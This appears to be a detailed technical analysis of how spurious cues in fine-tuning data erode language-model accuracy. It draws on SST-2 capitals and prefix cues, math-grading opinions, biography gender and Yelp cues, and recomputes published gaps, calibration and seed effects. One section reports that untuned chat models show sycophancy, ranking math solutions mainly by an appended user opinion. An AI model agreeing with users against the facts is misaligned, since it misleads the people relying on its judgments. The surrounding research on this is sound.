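| Cue and model | Cue-free accuracy at 0% | Gap at 90% | Gap at 95% | Gap at 99% | Cue-free accuracy at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Llama | 93.2% | 14.4 | 17.8 | about 51 | 49.0% |
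| Capitals, Gemma | 91.8% | 17.4 | 19.0 | about 39 | 60.2% |
| Prefix, Llama | same as for capitals | plotted only | plotted only | about 30 | about 70% |
| Prefix, Gemma | same as for capitals | plotted only | plotted only | about 15 | 84.2% |

In the table, both starting accuracies for the prefix and Llama's final accuracy with it are inferences. At a cue share of 0%, the training set contains neither cue, so the starting accuracy should be the same for both cues. Llama's final accuracy of 70% with the prefix follows from its gap of 30 points if its aligned accuracy was close to 100%, as it was in the other runs at the same share.

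The gap between aligned and cue-free accuracy overstates the damage, because aligned accuracy rises while cue-free accuracy falls. Aligned accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so with the capitals cue at 90%, cue-free accuracy was at most 85.6% for Llama and 82.6% for Gemma. If aligned accuracy was near 100%, Llama lost about 8 points on ordinary reviews and gained about 7 on reviews with the cue. Singh correctly concludes that a cue can harm a model's accuracy without causing severe bias, but the loss at 90% is roughly 8 to 10 points, smaller than the gaps of 14 to 17. Similarly, with the prefix at 99%, Gemma's cue-free accuracy fell from 91.8% to 84.2%, which accounts for only about half of its 15-point gap.

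Llama's cue-free accuracy of 49.0% with the capitals cue is as low as can be expected. In a Stanford course notebook on the treebank behind SST-2, Potts (2022) counts 444 positive and 428 negative sentences in the validation data. Always answering "positive" would score 50.9% on these sentences, and always answering "negative" would score 49.1%. Llama's result has a standard error of 2.2 points with 500 test reviews, so it is indistinguishable from either score.

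A model can reach this level without learning the cue. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on pairs of text features that always occurred together, then separated the features to find out which one the model had learned. When the two features were about equally strong, about 40% of the runs gave every example the same label and used neither feature. Singh's Llama scored about 100% when the cue was present, so it had not collapsed in this way. It had learned to tell capitals from lower case, and had learned little or nothing else that it could use on lower-case reviews.

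Singh treats the speaker prefix as a negative control, a cue that the model can detect but that does limited damage. That description fits Gemma better than Llama, which lost about 23 points of cue-free accuracy in the sweep.

### How steep the fall is

The abstract of the paper describes a "sharp rise" in the gap, while one of its aims was to find out whether robustness collapses smoothly. The printed gaps for the capitals cue allow two slopes for each model:

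| Change in cue share | Llama, per percentage point | Gemma, per percentage point | Llama, per halving of clean reviews | Gemma, per halving of clean reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 95% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 95% to 99% | 8.3 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 8.6 |

As the share of reviews with the cue rises, the number of clean reviews falls from 200 to 100 (one halving) between 90% and 95%, and from 100 to 20 (2.3 halvings) between 95% and 99%. Per percentage point, the gap grows 12 times as fast in the second interval as in the first for Llama, and 16 times as fast for Gemma. Per halving, it grows only four or five times as fast.

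Below 90%, the only available measure is the loss of cue-free accuracy. Between 0% and 90%, Llama lost at least 7.6 points and Gemma at least 9.2, or about 0.1 points for each percentage point added to the cue's share. This is 2 to 3 points each time the share of examples without the cue halves, about the same as between 90% and 95%. The curve is therefore roughly straight on the logarithmic axis up to 95% and bends downwards after that.

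The bend is probably too large to result from the random choice of test reviews alone. If the test samples were independent, the difference between the two slopes per halving would have a standard error of about 3 points. The measured difference is 11 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma, so the bend is clear for Llama and likely for Gemma. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs, which could be larger.

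For the capitals cue, "sharp rise" fairly describes the change at the highest shares. About two thirds of Llama's final gap and half of Gemma's appeared between 95% and 99%. But the gap was already substantial at 90%, and the figures can be explained without a jump at a particular share. Llama's accuracy may also have reached chance level before 99%. If so, its steepest slope was greater than 14.3 points per halving. The appendix plots mark a share of 97%, which would leave 60 clean reviews, but the paper gives no accuracy for it.

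For the prefix, the available figures are only enough to calculate an average loss per halving of the clean reviews. Between 0% and 99%, the clean reviews halve 6.6 times. Llama lost an average of about 3.5 points per halving and Gemma 1.1, compared with 6.7 and 4.8 for capitals. Singh says the prefix effect seems to level off earlier, which would make its curve flatter at the top than the capitals curve.

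### What lower-case text does to the test

Singh attributes the difference between the cues to how the models represent them internally. The dataset suggests another explanation, which Singh does not discuss. The supposedly cue-free test reviews may carry the "positive" value of the capitals cue.

The SST-2 rows on Hugging Face are in lower case, and *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) confirms that the dataset was released that way, in a parsed format. *UniCase* (2020), a paper on letter case in language models, reports that SST-2 is the only task with lower-cased text in GLUE, a widely used collection of language tasks.

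The version of the original treebank that Potts uses keeps its capitals, as in "The Rock is destined to be the 21st Century 's new \`\` Conan ''". If Singh used that version, the clean reviews were in mixed case and differed from both values of the cue. Singh names only "SST-2", which normally means the lower-case release.

On the lower-case release, the capitals experiment has design (b), in which the clean negative reviews are counterexamples. At a cue share of 99%, the 2,000 training reviews include about 1,000 lower-case positives and only 10 lower-case negatives. A model that has learned these proportions correctly should tend to predict "positive" for lower-case reviews, which include every review in the cue-free test.

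For an ideal learner with 93% content accuracy, this lean lowers cue-free accuracy to about 87%, 84% and 73% at cue shares of 90%, 95% and 99%. Gemma's accuracy without bias was slightly lower, at 91.8%, and an ideal learner with that content signal would score about 85%, 81% and 70%. The corresponding gaps can be set beside the measured ones:

| Cue share | Ideal gap, 93% content accuracy | Llama's gap | Ideal gap, 91.8% content accuracy | Gemma's gap |
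|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 14.4 | 14 | 17.4 |
| 95% | 16 | 17.8 | 19 | 19.0 |
| 99% | 27 | about 51 | 30 | about 39 |

This comparison is an inference from the published figures, not Singh's finding. At 90% and 95%, the measured gaps exceed the ideal ones by 0 to 3 points, at most about two standard errors. Up to 95%, correct learning from biased data is therefore enough to explain nearly all of the gap, without supposing that the models failed to learn sentiment.

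At 99%, Llama's gap is 24 points larger than the ideal gap and Gemma's is 9 points larger. The ideal gap grows by 4 to 5 points with each halving and has no bend at 95%, so the bend in the measured curves must have another cause, such as the difficulty of learning the content from so few useful examples.

The match at lower shares depends on assuming that the content log-odds are normally distributed. Another distribution with the same average accuracy would give different gaps. But the explanation also predicts that nearly all the extra errors should fall on negative reviews, which is easy to check and depends little on that assumption. At 95%, the ideal learner with 93% content accuracy correctly classifies over 99% of the lower-case positives but only 68% of the lower-case negatives. Singh reports only overall accuracy, so the published results cannot test this prediction.

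Another check would be to reverse the cue, with the positive reviews in capitals and the negative ones in lower case. The errors should then move to the positive reviews. Repeating the experiment on the treebank with its original capitals would also help, because clean reviews would no longer match the lower-case reviews exactly. But most of their letters would still be lower case, so a model might treat them as lower-case reviews anyway.

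### Five times as much training data

The comparison of remedies included ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 reviews at a cue share of 99%. Compared with the sweep at the same share, these runs had 100 clean reviews instead of 20 and about 469 updates instead of 94. With the capitals cue, Llama's cue-free accuracy was 69.6%, about 21 points higher than in the sweep, while Gemma's was 61.2%, only 1 point higher. With the prefix, Llama's was 86.0%, about 16 points higher, and Gemma's was 88.2%, 4 points higher.

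The ideal learner makes this uneven pattern easier to understand. It loses nothing with the prefix, because a missing prefix says nothing about the label. With the capitals cue it drops to 73% or 70%, however large the training set, as long as the cue share stays at 99%. Measured against that standard, the shortfalls in cue-free accuracy are:

| Model and training set | Prefix: ideal | Prefix: measured | Shortfall | Capitals: ideal | Capitals: measured | Shortfall |
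|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 2,000 reviews | 93% | about 70% | 23 | 73% | 49.0% | 24 |
| Gemma, 2,000 reviews | 92% | 84.2% | 8 | 70% | 60.2% | 10 |
| Llama, 10,000 reviews | 93% | 86.0% | 7 | 73% | 69.6% | 3 |
| Gemma, 10,000 reviews | 92% | 88.2% | 4 | 70% | 61.2% | 9 |

In the smaller runs, each model falls short by almost the same amount with both cues. This suggests that Llama had trouble learning the content from 2,000 reviews at this share with either cue, while Gemma had much less trouble. The larger training set removed most of Llama's difficulty, so its accuracy rose with both cues, while Gemma had less to gain. On this reading, most of Gemma's remaining loss with capitals comes from the proportions of the training data, which more data in the same proportions cannot correct.

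This interpretation does not fully explain Gemma's results. Its accuracy with capitals was still 9 points below the ideal in the larger run, so it should have risen at least a little, but it did not. With only one run at each size, this could be due to chance variation in training. The additional updates could also have strengthened Gemma's use of letter case as much as its use of content.

Differences in the test data complicate the comparison as well. The larger runs used 2,000 test reviews, but the labelled validation split listed by Hugging Face has only 872, so at least some of the test reviews must have come from elsewhere, most likely from unused training rows. Many of those rows are fragments, such as "in world cinema" (positive) or "sit through ," (negative). Fragments contain less evidence of sentiment than whole sentences.

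The labels are also less balanced among such phrases. After removing duplicates, Potts counts 42,672 positive and 34,944 negative texts among the treebank's training sentences and their phrases, so always answering "positive" would score 55%. If the larger test set had that balance, about 5 of Llama's 21 additional points with capitals could come from this higher baseline, and Gemma's result would be 6 points above that baseline.

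#### Clean examples or training steps

The larger training set increased both the number of clean reviews and the number of updates. Too few updates cannot fully explain the poor results in the sweep, because Llama reached 93.2% accuracy on unbiased data after 94 updates. But 94 updates may still have been too few when 99% of reviews carried the cue, because most reviews contribute little to learning the content once the model has learned the cue.

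The sweep allows a comparison between training sets with the same number of clean reviews. A set of 2,000 reviews with the cue in 95% of them has 100 clean reviews, as does a set of 10,000 with the cue in 99%. Each model went through its data three times, so it processed clean reviews 300 times in total. The smaller set had 1,900 reviews with the cue and the larger had 9,900, so training on the larger set also involved more updates.

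With the capitals cue, both models had lower cue-free accuracy after training on the larger set, which had five times as much data, because the additional reviews were nearly all biased. Llama's accuracy was about 82% with the smaller set and 69.6% with the larger one, while Gemma's was about 81% and 61.2%. The two sets should have given similar results if the number of clean reviews determined accuracy. The ideal learner responds to the proportions and loses 11 points in the same comparison, so Llama's loss of about 12 points is almost exactly what the lower-case explanation predicts. Gemma's loss of about 19 is larger.

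*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* found the opposite, that the number of counterexamples mattered and their fraction did not. Its counterexamples covered both ways the two features could conflict. The clean reviews in the capitals experiment include only one of these, negative text in lower case, since no positive review appears in capitals. This difference may explain some of the disagreement. The LessWrong author, who relied heavily on automated research tools, also thinks it more likely than not that at least one of the write-up's conclusions is wrong.

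The number of clean reviews may matter more for the prefix, where the ideal learner is unaffected by proportions. This cannot be checked from the published figures, which don't include accuracy for the prefix at 95%. Two more runs would separate the causes with 99% of reviews prefixed. Training on the set of 2,000 for 15 epochs would match the larger run's number of updates without adding clean reviews. Training on only the 20 clean reviews, for the same number of updates, would show whether the 1,980 prefixed reviews had helped or harmed accuracy.

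#### Memorized exceptions

The training errors recorded for one remedy give some indication of how Llama handled the exceptions. Singh first trained the model on the 10,000 reviews in the ordinary way for two epochs, then looked for reviews it still misclassified. With the capitals cue at 99%, Singh found only 7.

About 50 negative reviews in that set were in lower case. A model that labeled every lower-case review positive would have got all of them wrong, so Llama must have classified more than four fifths of them correctly. Yet after three epochs of ordinary training, its cue-free test accuracy was only 69.6%. If it got nearly all the positives right, it recognized only about 30 to 40% of new lower-case negatives. This suggests that Llama had memorized many of the exceptions instead of learning from them how to recognize negative reviews in general. High training accuracy on counterexamples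 is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to classify by content.

### Are capitals simply more conspicuous?

Singh chose capitals as a highly visible formatting cue, to contrast with a prefix that is explicit but unrelated to sentiment. This visibility is a reasonable alternative to the lower-case explanation. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) reports that in 13 models, text in capitals received more of the model's attention when the surrounding text was in lower case. Attention here means the weights that determine how much each token contributes to the processing of the others.

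However, that study did not fine-tune the models, and more attention did not reliably improve their accuracy. It also examined capitals within lower-case text, whereas the SST-2 experiments capitalize the whole review, so the capitals have nothing to stand out from. The drop in accuracy also appears on lower-case reviews, which have no capitals to attract attention.

*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* provides better evidence. Its 37 features included text in capitals and a fixed opening sentence. Features that changed the whole passage, such as its language or the use of digits in place of letters, were among the strongest when they competed with other features. Capitals also change the whole passage, so they could well be a stronger cue than a few tokens at the start of a review. However, inserted marks, which include the fixed opening sentence, were much stronger in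 fine-tuning than their effect on the model's internal activity would suggest, so the prefix is not necessarily a weak cue.

However, the difference could be this large even if both cues were equally conspicuous. The ideal-learner calculation does not assume that either cue is easier to notice, yet at a cue share of 99% it gives a cue-free accuracy 20 to 22 points lower with capitals than with the prefix. The measured differences were about 21 points for Llama and 24 for Gemma in the sweep, and 16 and 27 in the larger runs.

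The loss that each cue leaves unexplained is another reason for doubt. Before training, a classifier that gives both labels a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 per review. At a cue share of 99%, a model that used only the prefix would remove 99% of this loss, and one that used only letter case would remove 96%, because it would still misclassify the lower-case negatives. The prefix therefore leaves less loss to reduce by learning the content, yet it did less damage. Unlike the prefix, letter case is a shortcut that a model can still apply to reviews in the cue-free test.

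Capitals might also make the content harder to learn. Most language models divide text into tokens that depend on letter case, so "WIT" and "wit" have different representations, and a model may learn little from an upper-case review about the same words in lower case. The model in *UniCase* scored 92.8% on SST when both training and validation texts were in capitals and 92.9% when both were in lower case. A model can therefore learn sentiment from text in capitals, but this one was designed to handle case, and its training and validation texts had the same case. The results do not show how well Llama or Gemma could transfer what they learned from one case to the other. If the transfer was poor, the 990 negative reviews in capitals would have done little to help the model recognize the negative reviews in the test.

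### One seed and two small models

Most of these conclusions depend on single training runs. Singh used seed 42 throughout the main experiments, and an appendix shows additional curves for seeds 35, 470 and 3407. Singh describes these as runs in the caption but as "illustrative" variants in the figure's title and legend. The paper gives no accuracies, standard deviations or ranges for them, so it is unclear whether the additional curves are measurements or sketches of plausible variation.

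This matters most at 99%, where the model has only about ten negative examples to learn from among a thousand lower-case training reviews. A different seed could change when the model sees those examples and, if it also controls the sampling, which examples they are. With 64 reviews per update, about three quarters of the updates at 99% contain no lower-case negative review, compared with a fifth at 95%. In the LessWrong experiments, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which of two closely matched features the model learned. Llama's 49.0% could therefore be typical of such runs or unusually bad, and the bend after 95% depends on that figure and Gemma's 60.2%.

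The differences between the models are equally hard to generalize. Both have about a billion parameters. The paper describes both as instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests), but the Llama version it lists is only pretrained. Gemma's smaller losses with the prefix could come from its architecture, its original training data, its instruction training or the seed.

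## Experiments with other inserted cues and larger models

Models with up to 13 billion parameters also become less accurate as a cue becomes more reliable, and in most experiments accuracy falls most steeply near the highest agreement rates. The rate at which accuracy starts to fall depends largely on how hard the task is without the cue. At an agreement rate of 95%, fine-tuned models follow the cue almost completely on a hard task. On an easier task they still use the content, though less than an ideal learner would.

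### Stated opinions and gender at three agreement rates

Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. For the math grading task, they used 1,750 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and appended an opinion about the solution as the cue. For the occupation task, they used 2,000 biographies of attorneys and paralegals, with gender as the cue. The cue agreed with the label in 50, 75 or 95% of training examples. At 95%, the training sets contained about 175 counterexamples for math grading and 100 for the biographies.

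Each model was trained in two ways, with the loss computed either on every token of the chat, including the problem or biography, or on the answer alone. The test sets reversed the training association, so a model trained at 95% was tested on examples in which the cue was right only 5% of the time.

The main measure is AUROC. In math grading, this is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution in which the model ranks the correct one higher. A score below the chance level of 0.5 means the model ranks most pairs the wrong way round, as it will if it follows a cue that usually points to the wrong label.

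| Task and training loss | 50%, measured | 75%, measured | 75%, ideal | 95%, measured | 95%, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, all tokens | 0.706 | 0.380 | 0.37 | 0.062 | 0.07 |
| Math, answer only | 0.783 | 0.585 | 0.51 | 0.077 | 0.08 |
| Biographies, all tokens | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.89 | 0.271 | 0.48 |
| Biographies, answer only | 0.950 | 0.837 | 0.89 | 0.378 | 0.49 |

The measured figures are averages over the six models. The ideal figures are calculated from those averages and do not appear in the paper. The calculation assumes a learner whose content signal is as strong as the one the models acquired at 50%, with normally distributed log-odds. It then adds the cue's constant, 1.10 at 75% or 2.94 at 95%, to the log-odds.

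In math grading, the ideal learner accounts for nearly all of the drop in accuracy. Grading is hard for these models, so even a moderately reliable opinion outweighs the content. At 95%, accuracy on the reversed test was 5.9% with all tokens trained and 6.4% with only the answer trained, while a classifier that used only the opinion would score 5%.

The biographies contain much stronger evidence about the label. At 75%, the models were close to the ideal, or about 0.05 below it when trained to predict only the answer. At 95%, they were 0.21 below it, or 0.11 when trained to predict only the answer. The shortfall appeared with 100 counterexamples, whereas in the capitals experiment it became clear only with 10.

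### Separating the model from the test

The reversed test exaggerates the steepness of these curves because it changes along with the training set. A classifier that relied entirely on the cue would score 0.25 on the test for the 75% training set and 0.05 on the test for the 95% training set, even though its behavior would be the same on both.

Matton and colleagues also tested the models trained at 95% on balanced data, where the cue is unrelated to the label and a classifier using only the cue would score an AUROC of 0.5. For math grading, AUROC was 0.563 with training on all tokens and 0.583 with training on only the answer. For the biographies, it was 0.747 and 0.793, respectively. The models therefore ranked biographies well above chance when gender was uninformative, even though they ranked most pairs wrongly on the reversed test.

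Comparing the tests shows what the models do with each kind of pair. In some pairs the cue points the right way for both examples, in others it points the wrong way for both, and in the rest the two examples have the same cue value, so the cue cannot help to rank them. At 95%, the cue misleads on both examples in about 90% of the pairs in the reversed test, against 25% in the balanced one. A third test, matched to the training set, has the opposite proportions to the reversed test. With three scores and three kinds of pair, one can solve for the share of each kind that the models rank correctly:

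| Models trained at 95% | Cue right for both | Same cue value | Cue wrong for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, all tokens | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Math, answer only | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Biographies, all tokens | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Biographies, answer only | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.32 |

When two biographies have the same gender, the models still rank the pair correctly about nine times in ten, nearly as often as after training at 50%. When gender misleads on both, they are right only 20 or 32% of the time, compared with about 43 or 44% for the ideal learner. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore comes from the weight the models give to gender. In math grading, the figures for pairs with the same cue value probably understate how well the models rank by content. "Correct" and "unsure" statements count as the same value because both were equally strong evidence of a correct solution in training,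 but a model may still score one higher than the other.

The same method gives an estimate of the curve on a test that stays balanced throughout. The paper has no balanced result at 75%, so this estimate assumes that the models ranked by content as well at 75% as at 50%:

| Task and training loss | 50% | 75%, estimated | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, all tokens | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Math, answer only | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
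| Biographies, all tokens | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Biographies, answer only | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

On a fixed test, accuracy falls much more gradually as the share of training examples with the cue rises. For the biographies, most of the drop comes after that share passes 75%, but for math grading with all tokens trained, more than half comes before. When the content signal is weak, accuracy falls early and then levels off as it approaches chance. A stronger signal delays more of the drop until the highest cue shares.

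Paralegals in the source data were rare and mostly women, so Matton and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus, change the gender in many biographies, an equal number for each occupation. At least 456 of the 582 biographies in the reversed test are rewritten, compared with at least 66 in the matched test. Rewriting could make the reversed test harder, but models trained on balanced data scored only 0.01 to 0.02 lower on it than on the matched test, a difference far too small to explain an AUROC of 0.271 or 0.378.

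### Confident and wrong

A model that follows a cue can also assign high probability to wrong labels. Expected calibration error measures this by sorting predictions into ranges of predicted probability and comparing the average probability in each range with how often the label occurs. An error of 0.10 means the predicted probabilities are off by 10 percentage points on average.

| Calibration error on the reversed test | 50% | 75% | 95% |
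|---|---|---|---|
| Math, all tokens | 0.132 | 0.438 | 0.894 |
| Math, answer only | 0.048 | 0.237 | 0.893 |
| Biographies, all tokens | 0.069 | 0.102 | 0.572 |
| Biographies, answer only | 0.076 | 0.082 | 0.506 |

The error of 0.89 for math grading is about what correct training on these data would produce, so it need not mean that training broke down. A classifier that had learned only that the opinion is right 95% of the time would give a 95% probability to answers that are right 5% of the time, for an error of 0.90. On the balanced test, it would be right half the time, for an error of 0.45. The measured errors there were 0.452 and 0.454.

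The same models had errors of only 0.011 and 0.016 on the matched test. Their probabilities are accurate for data like the training data, so an engineer who checked calibration on a held-out part of the training set would find nothing wrong. High confidence on an individual text is also weak evidence that the prediction is correct, since the confidence comes from the cue.

### A shortcut that exists before fine-tuning

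In math grading, models already follow the cue before fine-tuning. The curves so far suggest a model that initially ignores the cue, because they start from a training set in which it is uninformative. But chat models tend to agree with the user, a behavior known as sycophancy, and Matton and colleagues found this in averages across all models. On the test that reverses a 95% association, the untuned models had an AUROC of 0.113, against 0.948 on the matched test, so they ranked solutions mainly by the opinion appended to them.

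The untuned models behaved quite differently when the cue was gender. Their AUROC was 0.762 on the reversed test and 0.814 on the matched one, so gender had little effect on their rankings. The strong dependence on gender after fine-tuning at 95% must therefore come almost entirely from the training data.

For the untuned models on the math task, the calculation by pairs gives an AUROC of about 0.31 on the test that reverses a 75% association. After fine-tuning at 75%, the measured AUROC was 0.380 when the models were trained on all tokens and 0.585 when they were trained only on the answer. Fine-tuning therefore reduced the models' dependence on the opinion, slightly in the first case and substantially in the second, even though the opinion was usually right in the training data. The 875 counterexamples in that data were apparently enough to correct a stronger dependence from earlier training.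 At 95%, fine-tuning slightly increased the dependence.

If a model already uses a cue, whether fine-tuning strengthens that shortcut depends on how the agreement rate in the training set compares with the model's existing reliance on the cue, as well as with 50%. Reliance after fine-tuning may rise as the agreement rate goes from 50 to 95%, but some training sets in that range may still leave it no higher than it was before fine-tuning.

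### Seven cues at three strengths

Zhou and colleagues had earlier tested more kinds of cues in fewer settings. They fine-tuned BERT, a 110-million-parameter model that predates chat models, and three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The models predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews, which of four emotions a short comment expressed, and the rating of a beer's palate (how it feels in the mouth).

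Three of the seven cues involve particular words: the word "honestly", any of 15 phrases with a similar meaning, and an opening sentence that names either a country or a city. Two involve style, with a language model rewriting the texts in either formal or casual English for one cue, and in imitation of either Shakespeare or Hemingway for the other. The last two are passages added to the beer reviews, one about either aroma or appearance and the other about aroma, with a rating that matched the palate rating.

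A strength of 1.0, 0.8 or 0.6 controlled the association in training. Both test sets kept the full association, in the original direction for the normal test and in the opposite direction for the reversed test. Unlike the reversed tests for math grading and biographies, these tests therefore stayed the same as the training data changed. The table gives accuracy on the normal test minus accuracy on the reversed one, in percentage points, at strengths of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0:

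| Task and cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, "honestly" | 2.8 / 8.5 / 27.0 | 0.7 / 2.1 / 4.6 | 1.5 / 4.0 / 55.7 | 0.6 / 2.6 / 5.5 |
| Yelp, country or city | 4.9 / 8.1 / 26.9 | 2.4 / 4.2 / 7.4 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 7.8 | 0.5 / 0.6 / 2.1 |
| Yelp, author's style | 7.2 / 11.6 / 27.1 | 2.9 / 3.7 / 5.6 | 4.0 / 6.8 / 10.6 | 4.9 / 6.9 / 9.9 |
| Emotions, "honestly" | 5.5 / 30.8 / 71.2 | 11.3 / 34.9 / 48.9 | 2.5 / 0.8 / 20.7 | 7.9 / 19.6 / 34.6 |
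| Emotions, country or city | 5.3 / 12.8 / 57.8 | 1.4 / 1.3 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.7 / 0.8 |
| Emotions, author's style | 18.6 / 36.3 / 55.0 | 9.2 / 28.7 / 44.7 | 21.5 / 35.5 / 35.4 | 22.8 / 44.2 / 57.2 |
| Beer, matching aroma | 2.5 / 5.6 / 21.7 | −0.3 / −0.3 / 2.4 | 0.0 / −0.4 / 9.1 | 0.3 / 0.1 / 27.8 |

Each BERT figure is an average over five runs. In all 12 combinations of task and cue that Zhou and colleagues tested, BERT's gap grew more between 0.8 and 1.0 than between 0.6 and 0.8. It usually grew several times as much, but the two increases were almost equal for author's style in the emotions task.

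The 55.7 for Llama 2 13B probably reflects a fault in the evaluation rather than an extreme shortcut. It appears to rest on a single run, and the accuracies behind it are inconsistent. The model scored 72.7% on the normal test but 17.6% on unmodified reviews. Half the reviews in the normal test don't contain "honestly", so even if the model classified every review with the word correctly, it must have classified enough of the others correctly to score nearly 23% on the unmodified set.

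#### Why full strength is a special case

The jump at 1.0 follows partly from the design. The Yelp training set had 1,900 reviews for each star rating. At a strength of 0.6, 760 of the five-star reviews did not contain "honestly". That number halved to 380 at 0.8 and fell to zero at 1.0, so only the last step removed every exception.

An ideal learner would give a review without the word an 11% chance of five stars at 0.6 and a 7% chance at 0.8, if the text itself gave no hint. At 1.0 it would give the review no chance, however much praise it contained. The reversed test is designed to expose this rule, because none of its five-star reviews contains the word. The experiment therefore compares two moderate associations with one that is absolute in this respect, and it has no measurements between 0.8 and 1.0. The fall in accuracy could be concentrated at 0.99 or spread evenly from 0.8 upwards.

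However, BERT did not follow the training frequencies exactly. No one-star review in training contained "honestly" at any strength, so an ideal learner would misclassify every one-star review in the reversed test, even at a strength of 0.6. At that strength, BERT scored 58.6% on the reversed test, only about 2 points below its 61.0% on unmodified reviews, so it had made little use of a rule that held without exception in about 2,850 training reviews. Fine-tuned models can thus depend on a cue either less or more than the training statistics would justify.

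The attribution scores support this. Zhou and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each token raises or lowers a model's score for a label, on 100 Yelp reviews. In BERT, the average contribution of "honestly" to the five-star label was 1.58 at full strength and 0.53 at 0.8. For the 15 similar phrases, it fell from 0.33 to 0.08. Yet the word's presence is equally informative at both strengths, since 40% of the reviews that contain it have five stars in either case. The strengths differ only in what its absence indicates about the label. The drop of two thirds in the word's contribution suggests that the 380 exceptions trained BERT to classify five-star reviews by their content and rely less on the word. The paper reports scores for only these two strengths, so they do not establish how few exceptions would have been enough.

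#### Accuracy without the cue

Zhou and colleagues also tested some models on unmodified texts. BERT's accuracy on unmodified Yelp reviews fell from 61.0% at a strength of 0.6 to 59.1% at 0.8 and 54.0% at 1.0, which is the same pattern as the gap on a smaller scale.

In the emotions task, accuracy on unmodified texts hardly changed across the three strengths (88.5%, 85.1% and 88.8%), but accuracy on the reversed test fell from 81.0% to 49.3% and then 20.3%. At full strength, inserting or omitting one irrelevant word made BERT wrong most of the time, a failure that testing only on cue-free texts would miss.

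### Which cues do the most damage

Style was the most persistent cue in the emotions task. At a strength of 0.6, BERT's gap was 19 points for author's style and 13 for formal or casual English, compared with 3.0 to 5.5 for the three cues that depend on particular words. The Llama models also had gaps of 9 to 23 points for author's style at this strength. Because the gap for style is already large at 0.6, it has less room to rise suddenly at the highest strengths, so its growth looks more gradual than for single words.

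Style affects every sentence, so a model has many chances to detect it. But rewriting a comment in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway may also make its emotion harder to identify. On the normal test, BERT scored 91% with "honestly" as the cue and only 74% with author's style, even though the cue was useful in both cases. Models would rely more on any cue if the emotion were harder to identify, so the results don't show whether style is especially easy to learn or the rewritten comments just contain less other information to learn from.

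Models also learn cues more abstract than a fixed word. None of the countries and cities in the test sentences appeared in training, but BERT's gap at full strength was still 27 points on Yelp and 58 on the emotions task because it had learned to distinguish countries from cities. Removing the most suspicious words from a dataset would therefore not reliably remove such a shortcut.

The feature-strength experiments, which the discussion of capitals drew on, offer a more general way to compare cues. They assign each feature a number for its strength. Across 663 pairs of features, when the two features conflicted, the model's log-odds for one over the other roughly equaled the difference between their strengths. Strengths fitted to the other pairs predicted which feature the model would favor in 92% of the held-out pairs.

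In the main comparisons of those experiments, the cue share was always 100%. The data gave no reason to prefer either feature, so the strengths measure which feature the model favors by default. They can help predict which feature a model will use when the share is 100%. At lower shares, exceptions provide evidence against the cue, and it should take more of them to overcome a strong cue. Whether a statement is true was among the weakest features, so a cue that transforms the whole text could badly damage a classifier meant to detect false statements, even at a share that would be harmless for an easier task.

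Which label is paired with which cue also matters. In a few cases, the model learned a different feature when the pairing was reversed so that happy texts were hedged and sad ones confident. Assigning each feature a single strength is therefore an approximation, and the overall pattern is more reliable than any individual ranking.

### What a larger model changes

Larger models seem to do better on Yelp. At full strength, BERT's gaps were between 19 and 27 points, while most of the Llama gaps were between 1 and 11, leaving aside the doubtful run. The advantage is less consistent in the emotions task. The country or city sentence had almost no effect on the Llama models, but with author's style Llama 3 8B had a gap of 57 points, slightly larger than BERT's 55.

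How well each model classifies from content may explain much of this contrast. On unmodified Yelp reviews at a strength of 0.6, the Llama models scored about 70% and BERT 61%. In the emotions task, Llama 2 7B scored 83% and Llama 2 13B 81%, both below BERT's 89%. If so, size helps where it improves performance on the task itself, because a cue must then be more reliable to outweigh the content. This does not explain why the Llama models resisted the country or city cue in the emotions task, where they were no better than BERT at classifying from content.

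The beer reviews suggest that larger models also need fewer exceptions. At a strength of 1.0, the added aroma passage always had the same rating as the palate, so nothing in training showed which passage mattered, and Llama 3 8B had a gap of 28 points. At 0.8, where up to a fifth of the 2,000 reviews broke the match, the gap vanished for all three Llama models, while BERT's was still 5.6 points. The gap therefore rose more abruptly in the larger models, from none at 0.8 to a sometimes large one at 1.0. However, Llama 3's gap at 1.0 had a standard deviation of about 13 points between runs, so its exact size is uncertain.

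The Llama models' robustness did not vary consistently with size. In the emotions task with "honestly" at full strength, the 13-billion-parameter model had less than half the gap of the 7-billion-parameter model, but the larger model's results had a standard deviation of about 25 points across runs. On Yelp with author's style as the cue, the larger model had the larger gap. Zhou and colleagues conclude that more parameters do not guarantee robustness, and the accuracies support this conclusion.

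Their macro F1 scores are less trustworthy for this purpose. Yelp's five ratings were equally common in the test set, so macro F1 should be close to accuracy, as it was for BERT. But Llama 2 7B with "honestly" at full strength had an accuracy of 72% and a macro F1 of only 0.51. The Llama models generated their ratings as text, and a few answers outside the one-to-five scale would produce this gap if each was counted as a separate class with a score of zero. In that case, differences in macro F1 would partly reflect how often a model gave a badly formed answer.

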